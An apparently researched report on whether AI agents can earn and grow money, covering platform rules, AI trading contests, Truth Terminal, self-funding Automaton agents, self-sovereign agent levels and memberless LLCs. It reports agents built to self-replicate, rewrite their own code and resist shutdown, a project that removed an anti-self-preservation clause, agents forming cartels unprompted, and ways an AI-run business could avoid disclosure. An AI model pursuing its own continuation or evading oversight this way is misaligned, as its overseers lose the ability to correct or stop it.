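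Upwork tells its users that "you - and you alone" may use the account and submit work on it, and it requires the client's consent for subcontracting. It is unclear whether handing all the work to an AI agent breaks these rules, which seem to have been written with human helpers in mind. Upwork itself offers an AI assistant, Uma, that helps freelancers draft proposals. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, notes in *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS* that research by Upwork's own institute found that AI agents struggle with real tasks and need strong human oversight.

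Automating an account without permission is a clearer violation. Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* warns that the company may ban users for running scripts, programs or browser extensions that act faster than a human, even if they do no harm. Users who want to automate something must apply for an approved Upwork API key.

In July 2026 Upwork added terms for an invitation-only trial that lets outside AI agents connect to users' accounts. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) summarises them, though a model wrote the summary and nobody checked it. An agent in the trial can search for jobs and prepare proposals and messages for the user to confirm. It cannot enter a contract or move money; the user must log in and do that personally. The user is responsible for everything the agent does and pays for each action, including drafts the user rejects.

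Every message or proposal from the agent must also carry a label telling other users that AI produced it. Neither the bank nor the IRS asked the sticker shop for a similar disclosure. With the label, clients would know they were dealing with an AI system, which supports the optimists' expectation that such businesses would be visible. But a freelancer outside the trial could paste an agent's work into the ordinary website, and no label would appear. The logged-in step is also weaker than it sounds, because an owner can approve a contract without reading it.

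Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small tasks, is stricter because its customers pay specifically for human judgment. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy*, a worker who uses a bot to complete tasks can lose their account and any unpaid balance. The site will also stop accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, according to a notice on its *Participation Agreement*.

If an agent's work on Upwork sells, the money goes to the account holder, who owns it just as the LLC owned the sticker shop's revenue. Many freelancers presumably already deliver work that is mostly AI-made. The platform's reports to tax authorities would show their earnings but not how much of the work they did themselves.

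The platform can also end such a business abruptly. In *After 14 years Upwork permanent ban*, a freelancer reports paying about $250,000 in fees over those years, which at 15 percent would mean roughly $1.7 million of work. In March 2026, Upwork emailed the freelancer about "irregular activity" and permanently closed the account within minutes, without a specific explanation. This is one person's account, but an AI-operated business that depended on a single marketplace profile would run the same risk.

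## Trading: Alpha Arena and Truth Terminal

A trading agent needs an account, some money and a market. It doesn't need clients or a seller's profile that a marketplace could close, and the person on the other side of a trade rarely knows who or what placed the order. For an AI system that could trade well, trading might be the simplest way to turn a small sum into a large one.

The start-up Nof1 tested this with real money in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, in which six language models each received $10,000 and traded without human intervention. They used Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange, and could trade only perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. A perpetual future is a contract with no end date that tracks an asset's price. Traders can use it to bet that the price will rise or fall,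 and can use leverage to take positions larger than the money they put up.

Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news. It could open a position, close one or hold. On 19 October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an account worth $10,259, made a leveraged bet of about $67,000 that bitcoin would rise. It held the position through 443 consecutive checks until the price reached its target. Bitcoin had risen 2.8 percent, and the bet added about 18 percent to the account before fees.

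The season lasted 17 days and ended on 3 November. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, and ForkLog gives final balances from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. The two reports agree on the two winners but not on the four losers.

| Model | Final balance (Protos) | Final balance (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
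| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62 percent, which is consistent with Protos' figures. By Protos' figures, the six models together lost 28 percent of their money.

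Fees were a large part of the problem. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, while Claude made only 38 trades. Qwen paid the most, $1,654, or more than 40% of its earnings before fees.

### What luck alone would produce

On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money. A week later, DeepSeek's total gain had fallen to 5 percent. If Nof1 had ended the contest on 27 October, both models would have looked like highly skilled traders.

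Suppose instead that a trader has no skill and takes positions at random. Its likely distance from $10,000 at the end depends on how much prices move. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, measured this for 6,400 positions that AI agents took at Hyperliquid prices. In the second-calmest sixth of them, the standard deviation of hourly price changes (a measure of their typical size) was 0.49 percent. Random movements partly cancel out, so the spread grows with the square root of time. Over the contest's 408 hours it comes to

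0.49% × √408 ≈ 10%.

Leverage multiplies this spread. A trader whose positions are worth twice its account would have a spread of about 20 percent. Twice is a cautious assumption, since Claude's open positions on 20 October were worth more than seven times its account.

If returns had a standard deviation of 20 percent, about two thirds of unskilled traders would finish with between $8,000 and $12,000 before fees. The best of six would finish with about $12,500 on average, slightly more than Qwen did, so Qwen's win isn't evidence of skill, though it may have had some.

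Real skill would be just as hard to detect. A skilled trader who averaged a 2 percent gain per contest would make more than 50 percent a year, but with the same spread, it would need about 400 contests, or almost 19 years of trading, before its average gain passed the usual statistical test. GPT-5's loss is harder to explain by luck because it is more than three times the spread. The model must have taken much larger risks, traded badly, or both. Nof1 had warned that early successes might be luck.

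The blog Flat Circle surveyed 11 AI trading contests and found that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two (ThinkAdvisor, 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg article).

### Later tests with more traders

In Nof1's next season, in late 2025, eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks. Each model entered four contests with different instructions and got $10,000 for each. ThinkAdvisor reports that the models lost about a third of the money overall and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Four of the six belonged to xAI's Grok 4.20, which gained 12 percent on average, according to ForkLog. Four profits are better evidence of skill than Qwen's single win, but the contests seem to have covered the same two weeks, so one good guess about technology stocks could have produced all four profits.

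A version of Grok 4.20 soon traded again in *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts that pay $1 if a particular event happens. In early February 2026 the Grok model was up by 15.5 percent, but by 9 March, after 57 days of trading, it was down by 20 percent. All six models lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent of their money. A contract bought for 50 cents might sell for only 48 cents a moment later, so a model that trades often can lose money even if its forecasts are as good as the market's.

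The same models lost only 1.1 percent on average over four weeks on Polymarket, a rival exchange where they could search for their own markets. However, one model made no trades there, and Grok 4.20 made only 18.

Barton and colleagues describe a much larger test that their laboratory ran in February and March 2026. In it, 3,505 agents using the same Qwen model traded meme coins (tokens whose value comes from jokes and online attention). Users deposited real cryptocurrency and set limits, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades (T.J., 2026, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*). Only 16.2 percent of the agents finished with a profit, and the median agent kept about half its money. Part of the losses came from the laboratory's deliberately harsh fee of 2.3 percent on every swap.

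Fees alone cannot explain the agents' losses in the laboratory's second test, that summer, when they traded at live prices but mostly with simulated money. They would have lost $148,000 in seven weeks even without fees. In one week in August, 15 percent of the active agents were in profit, compared with 53 percent of a sample of small traders on Hyperliquid. The sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well small traders did. The researchers also gave several leading models 416 situations recorded from the live system and found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of their decisions.

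However, public tests might miss the best AI traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, calls the results so far "indistinguishable from random" in the essay *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*. But Izydorczyk also expects outsiders who succeed to learn to keep quiet, because profits in competitive markets are worth more than publicity. This supports the pessimists, since the owner of the first AI system that trades really well would have good reason not to enter it in a contest.

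### Truth Terminal

A chatbot called Truth Terminal became much richer, on paper, than any of these traders. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher, launched it in mid-2024 on the social network X, where it posted jokes and manifestos. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions, according to the article *Truth Terminal*.

Crypto traders then created a meme coin, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), in response to the bot's posts. The bot endorsed GOAT to its followers, which helped raise the price. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* puts the bot's share of the tokens at more than a million dollars after the rise. Wallets linked to the bot and Ayrey were worth up to $66 million at their peak, devby reports.

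*An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) says that Truth Terminal made millions and now wants legal rights. But the bot legally owned nothing, and people controlled its wallets, so it could not spend the money by itself. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said in 2024 that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar entity. The article about Andreessen's gift differs slightly, saying that any withdrawal needed the approval of both Ayrey and a council.

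By early 2025 a foundation held the wallets and the bot's intellectual property. According to Coinlive, Ayrey described this as a temporary "guardianship" until Truth Terminal could become a sovereign, independent entity. The foundation is presumably the non-profit that devby calls Truth Collective, which Ayrey registered in 2025 to manage the bot's assets. Truth Terminal is therefore close to arrangement (a), except that the owner of record is a foundation that says it exists to serve the bot's goals.

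*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) puts the assets under Truth Terminal's management at $17,485 on 30 November 2025, about a third of the value of Andreessen's gift. This seems to be the latest public estimate, but it is shaky because Yu and colleagues had no wallet address with which to verify the bot's trades, and the foundation may hold more elsewhere. It is also not directly comparable with the $66 million, which included Ayrey's own wallets.

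### Profit and attention

Truth Terminal became rich through gifts and the attention that followed, rather than by trading, and that attention could vanish quickly. The GOAT token fell by half in a single day after a typo made people suspect that a human was writing Truth Terminal's posts, according to BeInCrypto.

The price of an agent's token may have little to do with how well the agent trades. Buyers once valued all the tokens of an agent called Axelrod at $22.7 million, although its treasury never held more than $2,244. Across 11 other projects, including Truth Terminal, Yu and colleagues found that the treasuries were up by $34.3 million in total by the end of February 2026, while the projects' token buyers had lost $191.7 million. Truth Terminal was an exception, because its treasury had lost money and its token holders were $24.1 million ahead as a group, though most of them had lost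 money.

Wealth of this kind cannot grow unnoticed, because it exists only while many people are paying attention. Trading profits fit the pessimists' expectation better because they can accumulate without attracting attention.

US law mainly restricts traders' conduct and does not require them to explain a profit or show that a human chose the trades. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and its Rule 10b-5 forbid fraud, manipulation and most trading on inside information, and the Commodity Exchange Act has comparable bans for futures. A case under Rule 10b-5 requires proof of intent or recklessness, which could be hard to prove if an agent devised the scheme without its owner's knowledge. An agent might well devise such a scheme, since some of the agents in Vending-Bench formed cartels without being told to.

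If a token is a security, its issuer must register the offering or qualify for an exemption, and anyone paid to promote it must disclose the payment. In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, said that typical meme coins are not securities, though other laws against fraud still apply to them.

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation comes closer to describing what Truth Terminal did. Since the end of 2024, its definition of market manipulation has included holding a token, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price without disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time. Ayrey discussed the bot's holdings openly, which would help in such a case, but followers' general awareness of them might not count as proper disclosure.

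### Limits on growth

Suppose an agent discovers that a token is 2 percent too cheap, and that every $10,000 it spends pushes the price up by half a percentage point. It buys, waits for the price to settle at the right level, and sells. It earns $175 if it spends $10,000 and $400 if it spends $40,000. If it spends $80,000, it earns nothing, because its buying raises the average price it pays by the full 2 percent. An agent with a million dollars would still make at most $400 from this discovery.

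In small markets, a trader's own orders soon begin to move prices. This happened to the agents that Yu and colleagues studied, which mostly held tokens whose total market value was under $10 million. Truth Terminal's foundation discussed how to avoid disturbing the market before it sold its holdings of another meme coin, Fartcoin, privately and off the exchanges, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*.

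Strategies also stop working when others copy them. In CCN's *Best AI for Crypto Profits?* (2025), Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the crypto exchange Binance, said of Alpha Arena that traders who share a strategy end up buying and selling at the same time. In Barton and colleagues' first test, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. An AI system that ran thousands of copies of itself would have this problem even without outside rivals.

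These limits are much looser for large company shares and government bonds, where hedge funds trade billions. But US brokers must identify their customers much as banks do, and an agent without an owner could not pass that check. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect such agents to rely on crypto wallets, which anyone with the keys can control. Wallet transactions are often public, but Yu and colleagues could not tell from them whether software or a person had made the trades.

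Section 13(d) of the 1934 Act requires anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares to file a public report naming themselves. For a company worth $1 billion with one class of shares, the threshold is $50 million. A trader who spread $1 billion evenly across 100 such companies would own 1 percent of each and would not have to file this report, although large investment managers have to file others. The rule does not cover meme coins, so someone could hold half of all GOAT without filing this report.

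## Agents that must pay for their own computing: the Automaton project

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source agent that has to pay for its own computing. Each agent buys computing with money from its own cryptocurrency wallet and stops running when it cannot pay. Wen's project, Conway Research, describes an automaton as a self-improving, self-replicating agent that needs no human operator.

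Most of Automaton's parts already existed, as *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) points out. The agent wakes at set intervals and looks for work, a feature that OpenClaw, an earlier open-source agent program, had made popular. Automaton also checks its wallet each time. It economises when the balance is low and shuts down when the balance reaches zero. The project's own marketplace, Conway Cloud, is meant to sell servers and the use of AI models for stablecoins (digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one US dollar). It requires no account or identity check, so no human would have to sign up on the agent's behalf. Christopher cautioned that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

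An automaton can edit its own code and launch "child" agents. It has three written rules, which its children inherit: do no harm, earn money only through honest work, and do not deceive, though it may keep its reasoning from strangers. *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a critique by the AI safety group COAI Research, objects that writing rules down does not make an agent follow them. An agent about to run out of money has the strongest incentive to interpret "honest work" loosely, and it can rewrite most of the software meant to enforce the rules. The group thinks that current versions probably cannot do serious harm.

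Its other complaint is about accountability, since the person who launches an automaton can audit it but does not have to intervene. If that person can still access the wallet, this is arrangement (b), a human owner who isn't watching. If they lose access, the situation is close to arrangement (c), with no human owner.

### Claims and evidence of income

Wen said in an interview that month that thousands of automatons were already running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents were using them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up.

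That is evidence of demand for computing but not of income. If Wen was buying the credits, he was paying for at least some of the agents, an arrangement Automaton was supposed to end. He was vague about which strategies made money and said that agents with a profitable approach would not advertise it. He expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well.

Secrecy could reasonably explain the missing method, but it explains the missing results less well. Anyone who knows a wallet's address can see its balance on a public blockchain, so Wen could have pointed to a wallet with a growing balance without revealing how it grew. Even that would not have proved that the money was earned, since a gift and a sale can look the same on a blockchain.

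*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a blog post by Tiphis in the voice of Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway Cloud, reports that the agent had about $7.61 left after more than 230 hours. It had launched 371 child agents to do short tasks, and none was still running. The post lists four ways of earning money that it says actually work, but doesn't report any income from them. It ends by asking readers for tips.

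### Similar agents with published accounts

Other people have run agents under similar pressure and published more numbers. The best documented of these agents is "sami", from OpenLife, a research project that adapted OpenClaw for agents with limited budgets. *OpenLife* (2026) says the researchers removed several of OpenClaw's default settings, including a clause against self-preservation, so that the agents could try to keep themselves running.

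On its fourth day, the agent sami reported that starting up cost $0.73 each time. Starting up 14 times had used $10.22, about half of the day's budget, before the agent did any work. After 79 days it had spent about $2,370 and earned $50, all from one client who wanted a bot, according to samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. Two publishing sites had closed its accounts without giving a reason. One marketplace for AI agents had rejected all its bids, and it had never gotten a job through another.

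The spending figure is uncertain. It equals 79 days at $30 a day, but three weeks earlier, samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You* had put the daily budget at $15. At that rate, the total would be $1,185, and sami would have earned 4 percent of its costs instead of 2 percent.

Sami did not cover all of its own costs. In *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, posted as samiopenlife after reviewers rejected its research paper, the agent acknowledged that "Someone else funds the API calls", meaning its use of an AI model. A more flattering version of the story spread later. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a claim from X that researchers gave six agents $600 each and walked away, and that only sami survived, by working like a freelancer. By its own account, the article relies on a single thread. Sami was still running,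 but its own posts suggest that a sponsor kept it going.

A developer in Poland ran a cleaner test in August 2026 and described it in *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a funding application. The agent started with 21.50 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and had 22.61 a month later, so it earned $1.11. Its server cost about $10 a day. The developer says the agent earned roughly 125 times too little, but thirty days of server costs come to about $300, or about 270 times its income.

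The agent's work seems to have been good. It entered 50 bounties (prizes for completing a specified piece of work), had no entries rejected, and won first place twice, once against 128 people. But it never found a customer. To see whether anyone else had, the developer counted the listings in a registry of services that agents can buy from one another. The 15,155 listings had total sales of about $32,000 in 30 days, 68 percent of it through a single gift-card service. The median listing made two cents a month. The other listings' combined sales, excluding the gift-card service, would have paid for about 34 servers like this agent's. The developer wants $8,000 to repeat the count every month, and acknowledges that one agent's failure might reflect that agent more than the market.

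Smaller accounts mostly agree. In *Building a Self-Sustaining AI*, Koylan describes an agent that submitted code to other people's projects more than 30 times, had three submissions accepted and earned nothing. *I am an autonomous AI agent* reports two sales worth $54 in ten weeks. Build or Die, another platform where agents must pay to keep running, lists 66 stopped agents on its page *The Graveyard*, including one that woke more than 900 times without getting a customer. The page isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, because users shut down some of the 66 and the platform lists running agents elsewhere.

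At least one agent reportedly did better. *I gave my AI agent $50* (itsMeBennyB, 2026) reports that an agent told to buy its own computer made enough for a Mac Mini by selling packs of prompts to AI users. The claim comes from the agent's owner, in a post that also promotes the product, and buying a computer once is easier than paying for computing every month. Still, the claim is believable, because a novelty with an appealing story can find some buyers.

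Nearly all of these figures are self-reported, and hobbyists with small budgets often choose cheap models. A stronger model might win more work, though it would usually cost more to run. No public account of Automaton or related projects yet documents an agent that has covered its own costs for months with income from ordinary customers.

### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues, who expect agents without owners to rely on crypto wallets, describe what an agent like Automaton would have to achieve. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, needs no fixed sponsor, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts when conditions change.

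Qu and colleagues describe four levels of increasing independence for AI agents. A level 1 agent can use tools, but a human sponsor pays for everything. At level 2, it covers its own costs but still depends on one host, which can switch it off however much money it has. At level 3, it can set up copies of itself with other hosts, and the group persists if new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down. A level 4 agent can also reliably revise its own strategies and code.

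Level 2 has an exact condition. Over a day, a week or some other period, expected revenue must at least equal operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C<sub>inf</sub> + C<sub>tool</sub> + C<sub>cloud</sub> + C<sub>tx</sub> + C<sub>retry</sub>

An agent's costs are running the AI model, outside tools, server and storage rental, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. In the researchers' example, an agent sells a poster design for $5 and pays $0.75 in running costs. It can spend the surplus on more computing, which lets it do more work, and once it has saved enough, it can pay for a copy of itself that also earns money.

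Automaton includes software for the higher levels, which lets its agents copy themselves and edit their own code. But copying helps only an agent that has already reached level 2, because if each copy costs more than it earns, 371 copies lose money faster than one.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested the same condition in a simulation where every cost was known. The main experiment had twelve separate worlds, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 each time it ran its model, and dropped out at zero. Agents could earn energy by solving security puzzles. Three puzzles appeared each day, worth 70 units in total.

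The agents earned 944 units by solving 62 puzzles. Their 18,349 uses of the model and 791 agent-days of running time cost about 3,840 units, four times what they earned, so they paid for most of it from their starting balances. Running six agents cost about 29 units a day, well under the 70 available each day, so better puzzle-solvers could have kept going. Zhang and Shang chose the prices, so the ratio of costs to earnings is not a forecast for real markets. These agents failed to cover their costs even though, unlike the agents on the registry, they had a guaranteed buyer for every correct answer.

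### What stands in the way

The April 2026 version of Qu and colleagues' paper lists several obstacles. Agents rarely complete long, varied jobs to a professional standard. Few tests measure revenue and costs together, so an agent can pass a test while losing money. Small early mistakes build up over long tasks. An agent that revises its own instructions can also get worse at things it used to do well.

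In a more optimistic version from one month earlier, Qu and colleagues cited the Remote Labor Index among evidence that agents could cover their operating costs on a range of tasks. In April they cited the same benchmark as evidence that agents struggle, which is the better reading because the benchmark does not subtract an agent's costs.

However, the March version gave more weight to obstacles outside the agent. Websites ban automated accounts, people can trick an agent into sending them its money, and work that paid well last month may not pay this month. Sami's troubles fit this list better, since it lost two accounts for unexplained reasons and a more capable agent might have lost them too.

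The authors expect these problems to delay self-funding agents without preventing them. An agent needs only one narrow task that pays, and it does not have to be profitable all the time. Costs are also falling. The Chinese company MiniMax advertises a model that can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. The authors also think that if a cloud company or government shut agents down, they would become rarer but would not disappear.

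The argument that such agents could exist is convincing, since an agent that needs $24 a day only has to find a few small jobs. But an agent that just breaks even accumulates no capital. To build large resources, it would need a surplus that it could keep reinvesting.

### How fast capital could grow

If a business reinvests, its capital next month is

next capital = capital × (1 + g(1 − t) − d),

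where g is the monthly profit as a share of capital, t is the tax rate on profit, and d is the share of capital paid out to the owner each month. The table gives the time it would take to turn $10,000 into $10 million. The 21 percent rate is the US federal tax on corporate profits, which the example treats as if the business paid it monthly.

| Monthly profit (g) | Tax (t) | Paid to the owner | Months to $10 million |
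|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | nothing | 73 |
| 10% | 21% | nothing | 91 |
| 10% | 21% | half of after-tax profit | 179 |
| 2% | 21% | nothing | 441 |
| 10% | 21% | all after-tax profit | never |

Tax delays the business by a year and a half, but the owner's withdrawals can delay it much more. An owner who takes half of the profit doubles the time, from about seven and a half years to fifteen, and one who takes everything stops growth. Most people who start a business eventually want to live on it. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share their income with their developers for the same reason, either through a common wallet or by giving them part of any surplus. An agent that kept all its profit would grow fastest, but its developer would have less reason to build it.

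The table's least realistic assumption is that g never changes. A return of 10 percent a month more than triples the capital each year. At that rate, once the business had $10 million, it would need to earn $1 million in profit every month.

Suppose instead that the market limits the business's profit to $5,000 a month. With no tax or payouts, its capital grows from $10,000 to just over $50,000 in 17 months, as the formula predicts. After that it adds $5,000 a month however much capital it has, and reaches $10 million about 166 years later. The machine in Vending-Bench faced this kind of limit. Online services may reach it sooner, because an agent that writes product descriptions, for example, needs hardly any capital, and a second million dollars would not bring it more customers.

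### Rivals with the same model

A business could respond by entering one new market after another. But anyone else who can pay for the same AI model can enter them too.

Suppose human writers charge $20 for a product description. An agent can write one for $5 of computing, so it charges $18 and makes $13. A second agent with the same model charges $15, a third charges $10, and soon the price is $5.50, which leaves 50 cents of profit. Then the model becomes 80 percent cheaper. Each description now costs $1 to write, but the rivals' costs have also fallen, and the price soon drops to $1.10. The margin is still 10 percent of cost, but that is now only 10 cents per description, so the agent has to sell five times as many to earn what it did before. Most of the benefit of cheaper AI has gone to the shops that buy the descriptions.

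Normally, sellers who lose money leave the market, which stops prices from falling too far. That may not happen if people run agents out of curiosity and are willing to pay for their computing. Bounties for computer code already show this pattern. Elif's Newsletter's *I'm an AI with $25 and a Mission* reports that bounties of $50 to $100 attract 10 to 25 competing submissions, most of them from AI agents. If 25 agents compete for $100 with equal chances, each entry is worth $4 on average. If each entry costs $5 in computing, the agents together spend $125 to win $100, a loss of $25.

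Competition takes time to develop, though, and the first agents to enter a market that humans still dominate could earn high profits. In the example, the first agent makes $13 per description until others arrive. But a temporary lead produces a fortune only if the returns are extremely high. A business that started with $10,000 and earned 10 percent a month would have about $31,000 after a year. To reach $10 million in that year, it would have to earn about 78 percent a month.

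A margin lasts longer when it depends on something rivals can't buy. One possibility is a better model, which got people better prices in Anthropic's test market. But this advantage disappears when a developer sells its best model to everyone, so it would last mainly for the developer itself or a customer with exclusive access.

Rivals also need time to match a good reputation, long contracts, a licence to do regulated work or loyal customers. These advantages usually belong to a particular account, company or person. An agent that loses its account loses its reviews, and a licence has an owner of record whom the authorities can find. An AI-operated business that grew large through such advantages would therefore be fairly visible, as the optimists expect.

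The owner of a secret, such as a profitable trading method or a private collection of data, would have good reason to keep the business small or divided enough that competitors did not look for the source of the profit.

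## Forming a company today: the Manfred agent and the company without members

Contracts, licences and bank accounts have to belong to a legal person, so an AI-operated business usually needs a company. In May 2026 ClawBank, a project that sets up companies and accounts for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio by itself. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, as saying that "to the company's knowledge" no AI agent had done this before. Manfred posts on X as Manfred Macx, the name of a character in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which also features a robot cat called Aineko.

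According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), the agent applied online to the IRS for a company tax number (an employer identification number, or EIN) and received it within seconds. It also opened an insured business account at a US bank and set up a wallet for more than 30 digital assets. Crypto trading was to begin by the end of May.

BlockEden.xyz also says that no human signed the founding documents. The blog Rentier Digital says that Conder signed as the LLC's "legal guarantor" and would answer for its debts. Both could be true, since a guarantor's promise to cover someone else's unpaid debts is separate from the documents that create a company. But they give opposite impressions of how independent Manfred is, and neither source is strong.

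### The names behind Aineko LLC

Ohio requires little information to form an LLC. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), one or more "persons" must execute the articles of organization, which create the company. The articles give the company's name and the name and street address of its statutory agent, who receives legal papers on its behalf and must accept the job in writing. They do not have to list the members. BizReport's *How To File The Articles Of Organization In Ohio* (2026) puts the filing fee at $99 and notes that Ohio requires no annual report, so the state may never learn who owns the company.

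It is unclear whose name is on Aineko LLC's articles or who paid the fee. The obvious candidates are Conder and Fraction Software LLC, the firm in Kent, Ohio, through which he built ClawBank. Either could sign, because both are legal persons. Manfred is not a legal person, so it could not sign on its own behalf. If it typed a signature into the state's website, that would be the signature of whoever operates Manfred, under the reasoning behind the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The claim that no human signed may therefore be legally wrong even if no human typed the signature.

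The tax number is better evidence that a human was involved. The IRS has accepted only individuals as responsible parties since 13 May 2019, according to Foster Garvey's *The IRS Continues Taking Measures to Enhance Security* (2019). For an LLC, IRS staff are instructed to ask for the Social Security number or individual taxpayer number of a member or owner. There is an exception for foreigners who have no such number, but it doesn't apply to online applications. If Manfred applied online, as BlockEden.xyz reports, the application should have named a human with a US taxpayer number. The quick reply isn't evidence of autonomy, because the online system gives every successful applicant a number immediately.

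The human named on the application must also control the company, because the IRS does not let nominees apply. A truthful application for Aineko LLC would therefore have named someone, probably Conder, who can direct the company and spend its money. If no such person exists, the company got its tax number through a false statement.

Other companies openly describe the human's part in the same process. In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a walkthrough by Meow, which sells business accounts, Anthropic's Claude filed the papers in Delaware, applied for the tax number and prepared the bank application. A human gave a Social Security number, a driver's licence and a selfie to Plaid, an identity-checking service, which sent Claude only a token confirming the result. Meow is more cautious in *The One-Prompt Business*, which estimates that an agent can do roughly 80 percent of the mental work of forming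 an LLC, but says that fully automated formation "doesn't exist yet" because two popular filing services still need a person to use their websites.

Manfred therefore probably did only clerical work. Aineko LLC seems to fit arrangement (a), with an owner in charge, or (b) if Conder has stopped watching. Still, an owner may now need only a selfie and a few minutes to form a company, so the IRS's limit of one tax number per person per day restricts mass formation more than the paperwork does.

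### A company that outlives its last member

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law already permits a company with no human owner at all, which would be arrangement (c). Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps for a person he calls the Founder:

1. The Founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The Founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides.
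3. The Founder transfers the system's hardware, and any intellectual property rights over the system, to the LLC.
4. The Founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The AI system still owns nothing, but it decides what the LLC does, and the LLC owns everything, including the system. An LLC can also do things that software cannot do in its own name. Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that agency law, which governs acting on someone else's behalf, requires both the principal and the agent to be persons.

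The system would not have to be clever. One of Bayern's examples is an online service that brokers cloud storage in exchange for cryptocurrency and only breaks even. But the system would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. The Founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

The first and third steps are uncontroversial. The second might fail if a court found the agreement too vague to enforce, but Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that the Founder can make the terms as definite as necessary. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step.

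More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this is only a default, which an operating agreement can change. The Act lists the dissolution rules that no agreement can override, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. On this reading, a founder could replace 90 days with 900 years. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern 2019) points out that New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. Virginia sets no default limit and lets an LLC start without members.

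The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks courts would not allow an LLC without members. According to Bayern's reply, Scherer argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Scherer also cites the statute's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that legislators wanted humans in control.

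Bayern's argument is stronger. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute lets an LLC exist for 180 days without members, so the definition cannot by itself rule out a longer period. The argument from pronouns is also weak, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

Scherer's broader objection, that the result is absurd, is harder to dismiss. Legislators created these periods to give someone time to appoint a new member after the last one leaves or dies. Lawyers do deliberately create companies without members, but these are mostly "shelf" LLCs waiting for their first owner, and Bayern acknowledges that they differ from a company run by software. A judge could hold that an agreement may extend the search for a new member but may not abolish it.

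Bayern doubts that the question would reach a judge in that form. Suppose a memberless LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. It is unclear what they could sue for, since the robot has not wronged them. Undoing the sale might give the seller both the house and the $350,000. A working business might have made millions of transactions before anyone challenged it, and a court would be reluctant to undo them.

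Even a successful challenge would not end the company at once. Dissolution begins a winding-up period that can last for years, during which the LLC can still hold property and go to court. Bayern notes that people who are not members can run this process, and suggests that an algorithm could too.

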